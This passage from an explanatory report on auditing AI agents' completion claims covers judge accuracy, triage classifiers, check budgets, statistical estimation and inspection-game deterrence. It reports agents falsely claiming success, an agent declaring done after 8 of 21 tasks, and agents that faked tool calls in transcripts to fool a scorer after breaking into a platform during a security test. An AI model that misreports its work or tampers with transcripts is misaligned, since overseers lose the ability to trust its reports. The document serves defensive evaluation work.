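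Advani explains this by saying that judges treat confident wording as evidence of completion. Three judges gave failed runs with phrases of completion a suspicion score 0.27–0.36 lower than failed runs with phrases of refusal. This gap is weaker support than it looks, because an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence that it did, so a sound judge would also be more suspicious of those runs. Removing the closing message is a more direct test. It raised Sonnet 4.5 from 0.576 to 0.640, so the wording does some harm, but the judge was still not much better than chance.

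Much simpler methods did better. Advani trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, giving little weight to terms found in nearly every run. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83–0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. When the training and test data could share tasks, the best classifier reached 0.94, so part of its skill probably came from recognizing tasks that agents tend to fail. That is a good way to estimate *p* for a company that sees the same kinds of requests every day.

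The classifiers don't transfer well to new domains. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the other way round, scored at most about 0.70, because it relied on the vocabulary of its own domain. Adding 50–100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised its score to 0.79–0.83. Someone has to check whether the task was really done before labelling each example, so a classifier for a new domain needs one or two hundred checks first. The classifiers transferred better to new agents, averaging 0.91 on models left out of training.

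On AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. The test set contained only failures, so these scores measure how well each method separates false claims of success from honestly reported failures, which the agent's own status field already does perfectly. They don't show how well either method separates false claims of success from true ones.

### What a flag is worth

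A classifier is most useful for *triage*, flagging the most suspicious runs for people to examine. When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of the τ²-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. Suppose 70 of 1,000 claims are false. The classifier would flag 100 claims, 50 of them false, and miss the other 20 false claims. The probability *p* that a claim is true would then be 0.5 for flagged claims and about 0.98 for the rest.

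In the running case, the evaluator checks the claims that the classifier flags and accepts the rest. This costs 2,500, with 500 for the checks and 2,000 for the 20 false claims that it accepts. Checking all 1,000 claims would cost 5,000, and accepting them all would cost 7,000. The classifier therefore halves the cost of the best policy without it, even though half of its flags are wrong, mostly because the evaluator doesn't have to check the claims that aren't flagged.

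Advani also reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, and concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many. But the published figures suggest that the comparison was unequal, because the recall, precision and flag rate of each method imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher on it, though its advantage is smaller than the triage figures suggest.

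### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's study date from 2024 and 2025. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer judges on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench. Some were general language models and others were *decision models*, which return a probability for a typed question without writing text.

| Evaluator on AgentRewardBench | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
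| The benchmarks' own rules (2025) | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model (2026) | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning (2026) | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (2026) | 89.3% | 54.3% |

Precision is no longer capped at 70%, but part of the change comes from stricter judging, since Opus 5.5 rejects nearly half of the real successes. AUROC, which measures skill separately from strictness, was 0.933 for Opus 5.5 and 0.887 for Kev-4B. Kev-4B's precision and recall are close to those of GPT-4o a year earlier, which suggests the real improvement is moderate. The 2026 runs are also a smaller sample.

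Subramanian's figures imply that 92 of the 292 runs were successes, and that Opus 5.5 passed 50 of the successes and 6 of the failures. So *p* is 50 out of 56, or 0.89, after a pass and 42 out of 236, or 0.18, after a fail. With the running losses, the evaluator should reject the runs this judge fails but still check those it passes. The judge's numerical score would allow finer distinctions than its verdict, and *p* might well be above 0.95 for claims with the highest scores.

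The AUROCs of 0.93 on AgentRewardBench and 0.64 on τ²-bench need not conflict. AgentRewardBench includes agents that obviously failed, such as those that went round in circles, which are easy to tell from successes. Its labels also come from experts who relied mainly on the same screenshots and actions that a judge can see, although they could look at the environment when the screenshots were not enough, whereas τ²-bench's labels come from the database.

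The mobile results are also encouraging, with the same reservation. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judge setups on 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Simply showing the model the actions and a sample of the screenshots worked as well as more elaborate designs, or nearly so. The labels came from people who watched recordings of the runs, and two viewers agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The best judges therefore matched the human labels about as often as viewers agreed with each other, but this doesn't establish that the viewers were right about the state of the phone.

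Judges with different underlying models tended to make different mistakes. The mobile study looked at *hard-core failures*, runs that at least four out of five judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, of which 30 were successes the judges rejected and 18 were failures they accepted. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, of which 71 were failures the judges accepted. An evaluator that acted on these verdicts in the running case would lose 2,400 with GPT-5-mini and 7,240 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, three times as much for 1.6 times as many errors. Someone choosing a judge should therefore consider the kinds of errors it makes as well as the number.

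The study also used judges to reward a phone agent during training. Rewards from a scoring program that inspects the phone's state produced an agent that completed 54.6% of the easier tasks, while rewards from the three judges produced agents that completed 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%. Two of the judges were equally accurate, and the one that accepted fewer failures as successes produced the better agent. The difference between those two agents disappeared on the full task set when Wang and colleagues compared the agents' final versions instead of their best ones.

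### Judges that check every step

Instructions can matter as much as the model. This can be measured exactly in the simulated shop in *trajectory-judge*, because each faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one edit. Mohammadi, its author, made 300 faulty runs of six types and kept 100 clean ones. For four of the types, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the clean run. One of these four types is a refund of the right amount without the required eligibility check.

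A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged, which here was zero. An 8-billion-parameter judge detected 99% of all faults, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

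The same 14-billion-parameter model that had scored zero flagged all 200 of these faults when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination fell to 0.69. An evaluator that has a judge read long traces should therefore also tell the judge to check each step.

The step-by-step judge was weak in the opposite place. One type of fault added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply, such as the cancellation of a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace. The judge caught one of these promises all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Its explanation usually mentioned the reply, but it did not compare the promise with the record. An evaluator of claims is looking for false claims like these at the end of correct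 runs, so testing the final message separately seems sensible, although Mohammadi did not try this.

These results come from artificial faults, all of which left evidence somewhere in the trace. When the same model controlled the shop's agent for 60 runs, a rule-based program found faults in 13, and the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of those. In most of the 7 it missed, the agent had stopped early and given the customer an answer that read like a resolution.

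### Putting a limit on false alarms

An evaluator can't tell from a judge's score of 0.3 how often a successful run would score that low. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for turning any judge's scores into a rule with a known limit on *false alarms*, meaning successful runs that the rule flags as failures. The evaluator can apply the rule while the agent is working and stop a run early if it is going wrong.

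The judge scores the run after every step. After step *t*, the method calculates

*M*ₜ = P(scores so far | failure) ÷ P(scores so far | success)

and it raises a flag as soon as *M*ₜ exceeds a threshold. Suppose that each new score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, and that the scores are independent. *M* then goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If these probabilities were known exactly, a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 1/20, or 5%, however many steps the run has. This follows from Ville's inequality, a theorem about quantities that do not grow on average. Under success *M* has an average of 1 at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

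These probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from past runs with known outcomes. By Bayes' rule, *M*ₜ equals the odds of failure given the scores, multiplied by the overall odds of success. A simple classifier for each step can estimate the first factor. Because that estimate may be off, the method replaces the threshold of 20 with one based on a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest value that *M* reached in each run and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Using the highest value accounts for a false alarm at any step, which makes it safe to check the same run repeatedly.

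The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the rule flags at most a share α of successful runs. The method needs at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) labelled successes, which is 59 if both α and δ are 5%. With fewer, it sets an infinite threshold and never flags anything. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the old ones, so a new version of the agent may need a new set of labels.

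Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives Sadhuka and colleagues tried. On one dataset, stopping runs early when they seemed likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

The guarantee limits wrongly rejected successes, but an evaluator in the running case is more worried about wrongly accepted failures. A rule that never flags anything meets the guarantee because it has no false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping success and failure limits missed failures instead. Neither version provides *p*. If 930 of 1,000 claims are true and α is 5%, the rule may flag up to about 46 true claims, and how many of the 70 false ones it flags depends entirely on the judge. If the scores are distributed the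 same way in successes and failures, no threshold does better than guessing.

### Two states, one trace

Some of the errors above come from careless reading, and better models will presumably make fewer of them. Others would remain with a perfect reader. Suppose that two runs leave the same trace, but the task was completed in one and not in the other. A trace judge receives the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict, or the same probabilities of each verdict if it answers with some randomness:

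P(flag | trace, success) = P(flag | trace, failure)

However intelligent a judge is, it can't tell a faulty run from a clean one if it sees the same request and reply for both. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge that saw only the request and the reply gave identical verdicts, stated confidence and written explanations for the faulty run and its clean original in all 151 pairs.

At best, a judge can know what fraction of such runs succeed. If the traces in the refund example differ only in whether the payment tool confirmed the refund, a perfect judge gives a *p* of 0.97 to each of the 74 confirmed claims and 0.5 to each of the other 16. Its AUROC is then 0.85, and more training can't raise it. Without checks, the evaluator's lowest possible loss is 360, with 200 from the two false claims it accepts and 160 from the eight true claims it rejects. Checking the 16 uncertain claims reduces the total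 to 280.

Real traces are rarely identical, since they contain times and reference numbers, but the argument holds as long as the differences have nothing to do with success. Better logging can also easily overcome some limits of this kind. The phone judges sometimes failed because the screenshots didn't show that a setting had changed, and a log of the setting would have shown it. But a log can't include a decision that a bank makes three weeks later. To learn that decision, the evaluator has to look at the environment itself, either by querying it or by using a probe, which is an action the evaluator takes there to gather evidence.

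Park and Choi tested whether a stronger judge could make up for missing access. In their pilot, success depended on simulated users whom neither the agent nor the judge could observe. The strongest judge read the whole product, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the judge could tell from the product whether a change had worked, the same judge did not wrongly accept any changes. The pilot was small and used one agent, but the difference between the two tasks is what we would expect from the argument.

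An agent can also deliberately make a false trace look identical to a real one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test (cited in Smyth et al.). Some of these agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A judge can use tool outputs as evidence only if the evaluator's own software records them somewhere the agent cannot write to.

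## Which claims should get a limited number of checks?

The rule for checking a single claim assumes that the evaluator can do every check worth doing, but often it can't. A support team, for example, may have two people who can look into a total of 40 refunds a day, however many claims the agent makes. Each check used on one claim then leaves one fewer for the others.

### Ranking claims by what a check would save

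To prevent as much loss as possible, the evaluator should start with the claims where a check is worth the most and continue down the list until the budget runs out. Ignoring the resources it uses, a perfect check is worth the smaller of (1 − *p*)*A* and *pR*. The five claims below use the losses from the running example, *A* = 100 and *R* = 20.

| *p* | Expected loss if accepted | Expected loss if rejected | Verdict without a check | Value of a check |
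|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.8 | Accept | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | Accept | 10 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Reject | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | Reject | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 2 | Reject | 2 |

If there is only one check, it should go to the claim at 0.8, which reduces the total expected loss from 39 to 23. The next two should go to the claims at 0.9 and 0.5, in either order. Checking the claim at 0.1, the most suspicious of the five, helps only in the one case in ten where the agent did the work, because the evaluator would reject the claim without a check.

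A limited budget sets a threshold, the minimum gain that justifies a check. With one check available, any threshold between 10 and 16 selects the right claim. At a threshold of 12, for example, the interval for checking runs from 12/20 = 0.6 to 1 − 12/100 = 0.88, and only the claim at 0.8 falls inside it. With three checks, the threshold can be anything between 2 and 10. Economists call this threshold a shadow price because it acts like a price per check that nobody pays. It is useful when claims arrive one at a time and the evaluator can't wait until the end of the day to rank them. The evaluator can start with yesterday's threshold, check every claim where the gain would exceed it, and raise it if the checks are running out too fast. The threshold also shows when to enlarge the budget. An evaluator with one check would gain 10 from a second, so it should be willing to spend up to 10 on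 it.

When some checks take longer than others, the evaluator should divide the value of each check by the time it takes. Suppose the claim at 0.8 needs an hour on the phone to a bank, while the claims at 0.9 and 0.5 need 15 minutes each. The long check saves 16 per hour and the short ones save 40 per hour, so the short ones come first. When the total time is short, this ranking can be slightly wrong because the next check may not fit into the time left.

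Differences in the stakes can matter more than differences in *p*. If one of the refunds is so large that *A* is 1,000, checking the claim about it is worth 19.6 at *p* = 0.98. That claim then ranks ahead of all five in the table, although it is very probably true.

The ranking also assumes that checking one claim gives no information about the others. Suppose ten refunds were issued during the same outage, each has a *p* of 0.5, and either all of them arrived or none did. One check then settles all ten and is worth 100 instead of 10.

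### When suspicion is the right ranking

Many review systems send the most suspicious cases to a person. This is right if the evaluator isn't allowed to reject a claim without checking it, for example because company policy requires a staff member to look at the account before reopening a case. The evaluator must then either check a claim or accept it, so a check is worth (1 − *p*)*A*. For the five claims that gives 1, 10, 20, 50 and 90, so the first check goes to the claim with *p* = 0.1.

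Ranking by suspicion also works when every *p* is above 0.833, since the evaluator would accept all of those claims without a check. It roughly works for a classifier like Advani's, whose flags were right half the time, because a check on a flagged claim is worth 10, compared with about 2 for an unflagged one. But if a better classifier flagged only claims with a *p* of 0.05, a check on one of those would be worth 1, so the evaluator should reject them all and use its checks on the claims the classifier passed.

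### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this problem with parts from suppliers, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule with his examples. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

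One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company tested them all, which wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, by contrast, inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have inspected them all.

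If an evaluator can't tell an agent's claims apart, it should check either as many as it can or none, because every check has the same expected benefit. Suppose 7% of the claims are false, and the expected loss is 7 for an unchecked claim and 5 for a checked one. Each check then reduces the total expected loss by 2, no matter how many the evaluator has already done. If it can run only 40 checks for 1,000 such claims, it should use all 40, and it makes no difference which claims get them.

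Deming's break-even share of defective parts corresponds to *c*/*A*, the chance that a claim is false at the upper end of the checking interval. His rule has no lower end because the factory never throws away a part without inspecting it.

The rule assumes that there is only one kind of part, that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, that a defective part always makes the product fail that test while a good part never does, and that replacement parts are available. The two assumptions about the test fit agents badly. If nobody ever discovers that a refund didn't arrive, the company has no repair bill showing the loss, so it can easily set *A* too low.

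The process also has to be in statistical control, meaning the share of defective parts stays stable apart from chance variation. SPC for Excel adds that "no inspection" therefore still means inspecting enough parts to know that the share is stable. A new version of an agent is like a new supplier. Baudin (2017), writing about manufacturing, describes the practice of accepting parts from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspecting every part from new ones until the situation improves.

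Once the evaluator can tell claims apart, it can apply the rule to each group separately. With the refunds, it checked all 16 claims that lacked a confirmation and none of the other 74.

### Limiting errors among the unchecked claims

Some organisations would rather set a maximum error rate than put numbers on *A* and *R*. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ask how much human review a trace judge can replace under such a limit. Their rule rejects runs that score below a lower threshold, accepts runs that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. They set the thresholds using runs with known outcomes, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 10% of automatic acceptances and at most 10% of automatic rejections are wrong.

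A 4-billion-parameter judge trained for this purpose could reject about 30% of tool-use runs and 59% of web runs within that limit. At six minutes per review, this saves 30 hours per thousand tool-use runs and 59 hours per thousand web runs. A much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, could reject 70% of the web runs but none of the tool-use runs. On the larger of two code-repair collections, no judge could decide any runs automatically, because the tests that determined success never appeared in the trace.

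Nearly all of these savings came from rejecting failures, and the judges could rarely accept successes within the limit. In each of the seven collections, fewer than half of the runs succeeded, which probably made failures easier to pick out. An evaluator whose agent usually succeeds mostly needs to accept successes without checking them. It would also want a stricter limit on acceptances, because in the running case it should accept an unchecked claim only if the chance of error is below 5%.

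Gan and colleagues also found that the usual way of setting such thresholds can fail when several agents attempt the same tasks, because attempts at a hard task tend to fail together. On one collection with a 20% error limit, the usual method left only 2% of runs for people. The error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of random redraws of the task set, instead of the guaranteed 5%. Their own method redraws whole tasks to set the thresholds. It is an approximation, but its guarantee held in simulations with as few as 20 tasks.

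### Estimating how often the agent succeeds

An evaluator may care more about the agent's overall success rate than about individual verdicts. Targeted checks give a misleading estimate of that rate, as the 16 refund checks showed.

A trace judge can score every run, but its pass rate is biased too, and can be too high or too low. On the AgentRewardBench runs that Subramanian used, the true success rate was about 32%, but Kev-4B's verdicts imply about 42% and Claude Opus 5.5's imply about 19%.

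An evaluator can correct the judge's average by judging every run and checking a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). When used to estimate an average, the method is close to a technique survey statisticians had long used.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 runs, and the evaluator checks 100 of them at random. For each checked run, the correction is the true outcome minus the judge's verdict, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. In this sample, the judge passed 14 failures, giving 14 corrections of −1, and failed 2 successes, giving 2 corrections of +1. The other 84 corrections are 0. The mean correction is −0.12, so the estimated success rate is 80% − 12%, or 68%.

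The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(variance of the corrections ÷ number of checks + variance of the verdicts ÷ number of judged runs)

Here the standard error is √(0.1456/100 + 0.16/1,000), or about 4.0 percentage points. If the evaluator ignored the judge and used only the 100 checks, the estimate would also be 68%, but with a standard error of 4.7 points. Reducing that to 4.0 would take about 135 checks, so a judge that is wrong on 16% of runs replaces about 35 checks, and the evaluator still needs the other 100.

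Using the judge alone would be much worse. Its average has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so its 95% interval is roughly 77.5% to 82.5%, centred on the wrong number. Judging more runs would narrow the interval without moving it towards 68%. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on uncorrected judge scores too often show differences that don't exist. For many measures of judge-human agreement, this risk was highest when the agreement counted as "almost perfect", so a high agreement score doesn't justify skipping the correction.

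Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and regards anything below 0.2 as too poor to use. Arawjo's software also does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.39, which is borderline. A weak judge's scores can also be given less weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which gives the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66, and it lowers the standard error from 4.0 to 3.8 points.

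These standard errors assume independent runs. If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the evaluator should spread its checks over as many tasks as possible. In Gan and colleagues' data, 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks carried about as much information as 30 independent runs.

### Checking where the judge is unsure

Random checks are unbiased but wasteful, since many of them go to runs that the judge almost certainly got right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to concentrate checks on uncertain runs without biasing the estimate. Each run gets its own probability π of a check. When the evaluator does check a run, it divides the correction by π:

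estimate = average over all runs of [judge's verdict + (true outcome − judge's verdict) × *ξ*/π]

where *ξ* is 1 if the evaluator checked the run and 0 if it didn't. A run with a 4% chance of a check stands in for 25 similar runs, most of which nobody looked at. If π is the same for every run, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge in the example is guessing on 300 of the 1,000 runs and gets half of them wrong, but makes only 10 errors on the other 700. With 100 checks, the best plan gives each uncertain run a 24% chance of a check and each confident run a 4% chance, or about 72 checks on uncertain runs and 28 on confident ones. The standard error falls from about 4.0 to 3.1 points. Using checks alone, an evaluator would need about 230 to do as well. In experiments on opinion, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès found that the method can use over 80%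 fewer labels than a conventional method.

The main risk is that the judge makes more errors than expected in the runs where it is confident. If it made 70 errors there instead of 10, the same plan would have a standard error of about 4.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The estimate would be less precise because each unexpected error would count 25 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adapts the method for poor uncertainty scores.

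*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best probabilities of checking each run when judging also costs money. The chance of a check should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that run, capped at 1. For a judge that predicts a calibrated *p*, that error is *p*(1 − *p*). The five claims from before should then get checks in a ratio of about 1 : 3 : 4 : 5 : 3. The claim at 0.5 now gets the highest chance of a check, instead of the claim at 0.8, because *A* and *R* don't affect a success rate. Even the claim at 0.99 needs some chance of a check, since a group of runs that is never checked could contain any number of undetected errors.

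Their formulas also show how many runs to judge. If a verdict costs a fiftieth of a check, an evaluator that uses the judge from the example and checks at random should check about 24% of the runs it judges. Judging more runs and checking only 10% of them would give a worse estimate for the same money. If the judge were wrong on more than about 21% of runs, the evaluator should drop the judge and spend all the money on checks. These figures depend on error rates that nobody knows at the start, so the evaluator has to estimate those rates from its first checks.

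The best plan depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) derives separate plans for other quantities, such as an odds ratio, which could compare how often two groups of runs succeed.

### Checking part of a long report

A single claim can also be too long to check in full. Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 statements, 2 of them false, and a reviewer has time to check 5 statements at random. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the chance that the reviewer finds nothing wrong. With *n* statements, *f* of them false, and *b* checks, it is

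C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* statements from *n*. For this report the result is 0.76, so the reviewer would pass it about three times in four.

A pass is therefore weak evidence. If half of all such reports are free of errors and the other half contain two false statements, then by Bayes' rule a pass raises the probability that a report has no errors from 0.5 to only 0.57. In the running case, the evaluator needs a probability of 0.833 to accept without a further check. It would reject the report whether it passed or failed, so the five checks can't change its verdict. It would have to check 22 of the 40 statements before a pass could do so, although it could stop as soon as it found a false one.

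The problem gets worse as reports get longer. If a report contains two false statements and the reviewer checks five statements, it passes 22% of the time when it has 10 statements and 88% of the time when it has 80. An agent can therefore make a bad report more likely to pass, even unintentionally, by adding true statements. For a report that passes to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free, the reviewer must check 5 of 10 statements but 40 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that reviewers should check more statements in longer reports or limit the length of reports.

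The formula was tested on artificial reports assembled from datasets of true and false statements, and the results matched it closely. A close match was almost guaranteed, because the statements were drawn at random and the dataset labels were treated as always correct. In real reports, some statements matter much more than others and errors may cluster in one part, so a reviewer who knows the subject can probably do better than checking statements at random.

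A few checks are enough when errors are common. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and said it was done after 8. The system's auditor checked every required cell and sent the agent back to work, but checking just three random cells would have had a 96% chance of exposing the false claim.

### Choosing a moment during the run

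An evaluator can also use its limited checks while the agent is still working. The closest evidence comes from coding agents. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) study a system that selects actions and does not audit claims. At certain steps, the agent proposes several next actions, and a verifier picks one before the agent acts. In a preliminary experiment on 500 software tasks, they varied which steps used this process, with MiniMax-M2.7 as both agent and verifier.

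| Steps where the verifier compared five actions | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| While fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| When claiming completion | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

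Verification was most worthwhile when the agent was about to say it had finished. This makes sense, because stopping too early is a mistake the agent can't correct later. But the evidence is weak. The gain over no verification is five or six tasks out of 500, each of the other settings had only one run, and repeated runs without verification varied by more than a percentage point. The costs also leave out the model that decided which phase the agent was in.

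The finished system uses a small trained model to decide when to compare actions. It raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2% while intervening at 3.4% of steps, and total cost rose by 9%. With a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% and total cost rose by 13%. With either agent, comparing actions at every step cost at least twice as much as no verification and solved fewer tasks than the selective system.

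Zou and colleagues also told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The share of solved tasks fell to about 70%. How the agent moved from exploring the code to fixing it also changed, so the request for diverse proposals probably disrupted its work, though the experiment can't separate that from the effect of knowing about the verifier.

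## How often must claims be checked to deter false ones?

The rules so far take each claim's success probability as given, which suits an agent whose reports don't depend on what the evaluator checks. If the agent adapts its reports to the checking policy, the evaluator's problem is no longer purely statistical but strategic. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey that covers arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance, treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing that becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it did.

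A language model can respond to how often its claims are checked if training rewards it based on the evaluator's verdicts, if its instructions describe the checking policy, or if it is shown verdicts on earlier work. Otherwise, halving the number of checks doesn't change how often it makes false claims.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and knows it. Let *g* be its gain from an accepted false claim, and *P* its penalty if a check exposes the claim, both measured against admitting the failure. The evaluator checks each claim with probability *q*, never makes a mistake when it checks, and accepts the claims it doesn't check. A false claim is then worth, on average,

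(1 − *q*)*g* − *qP*

to the agent. This is zero or less, so that lying doesn't pay, when

*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*)

When *g* and the penalty *P* both equal 1, the evaluator has to check half of all claims. With the same *g*, it has to check a tenth of them if the penalty is 9, and all of them if there is no penalty. The required rate is higher if checks miss some failures.

This condition does not include the evaluator's losses *A*, *R* and *c* or the agent's success rate. The rule for a single claim used those losses but not what the agent stood to gain.

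The condition applies only to an agent that knows it has failed. An agent that is unsure may still claim success, because the claim might be true. With *g* = *P* = 1 and half of all claims checked, an agent that is 50% sure it succeeded gains 0.5 on average by claiming success. With a penalty of 9 and the same check rate, it would gain on average only if it were more than 80% sure. A penalty larger than the condition requires can therefore also discourage careless claims.

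### When the evaluator decides claim by claim

Suppose the agent completes 70% of its tasks, *g* = *P* = 1, and the evaluator's losses are those of the running example, *A* = 100, *R* = 20 and *c* = 5. The agent always claims success when it succeeds. The evaluator doesn't commit to a policy in advance, and after each claim it chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

If the agent admits every failure, all its claims are true and each check loses the evaluator 5 for no benefit, so the evaluator stops checking. The agent then does better by claiming success every time. That makes 30% of claims false, so the evaluator checks them all, and the agent goes back to admitting its failures. Since neither side can settle on a fixed choice, the only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides randomise and each side's rate gives the other the same expected payoff from each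 of its options.

The evaluator is indifferent between accepting and checking when 5% of claims are false, which is the upper end of its checking interval. If the agent misreports a share *m* of its failures, this means

0.3*m* ÷ (0.7 + 0.3*m*) = 0.05

so *m* is about 0.12. The agent is indifferent when the evaluator checks half of its claims. About 74 tasks in 100 end with a claim of success, and each claim costs the evaluator 5 on average whether it checks or accepts, so the loss is about 3.7 per task.

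*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives general formulas showing that each side's rate in this equilibrium depends only on the other side's payoffs. Raising the penalty *P* from 1 to 9 therefore lets the evaluator check a tenth of claims instead of half, but the agent still misreports 12% of its failures and the loss is still 3.7. Reducing the burden of each check does reduce lying. If *c* falls from 5 to 1, the agent misreports only about 2% of its failures.

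These numbers apply to perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. Neither a support team nor a training algorithm does that, so in practice the two rates may well keep changing in response to each other, cycling around the equilibrium instead of settling there.

### When the evaluator commits itself

Suppose the evaluator commits in advance to checking half of all claims, and the agent responds to that policy. The agent gains nothing by lying, so it admits its failures. In 100 tasks there are 70 claims, all true, and 35 checks. The loss is 0.35 × 5, or 1.75 per task, which is less than half the loss without commitment.

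The evaluator checks claims at the same rate whether or not it can commit to that rate. Von Stengel (2014) proves this for a general class of games in *Recursive Inspection Games*. When the inspector can commit, the inspected party complies and is no worse off, and the inspector does better. Commitment also makes penalties useful to the evaluator, because with *P* = 9 it can check a tenth of claims and lose only 0.35 per task.

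When a checking policy successfully deters false claims, its checks look unnecessary afterwards. Over 1,000 tasks, the evaluator runs 350 checks and finds no false claims. Judged one at a time, none of those checks was worth running, because *p* was 1 for every claim. A manager who sees this record may cut the rate to 40%. A false claim is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the agent, and once the agent has adjusted, it claims success after all 300 failures. The evaluator now runs 400 checks and accepts 180 false claims, which raises the loss from 1.75 to 20 per task.

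If the record contains no false claims, the manager can't tell from it whether the checking policy is deterring the agent or the agent would have been honest anyway. Checking a separate batch of tasks less often would help distinguish the two, as long as the agent can learn that the rate has changed.

Von Stengel also studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. A support team with 40 checks a day faces the same problem if its agent can tell when all 40 have been used. The team can avoid this by hiding the count, or by deciding at random whether to check each claim and carrying out however many checks result.

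### Which reports need checking

Economists worked out much of this for borrowers and taxpayers. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that knows its project's return and an investor who can learn it only through verification, which the firm pays for. Verification is always accurate, and the two sides agree before the project starts when it will happen and who then pays what. The best such contract without random checks requires the firm to pay a fixed sum unless the return falls below a cut-off, in which case the firm asks for verification and pays less. This resembles ordinary debt, with bankruptcy proceedings as the verification.

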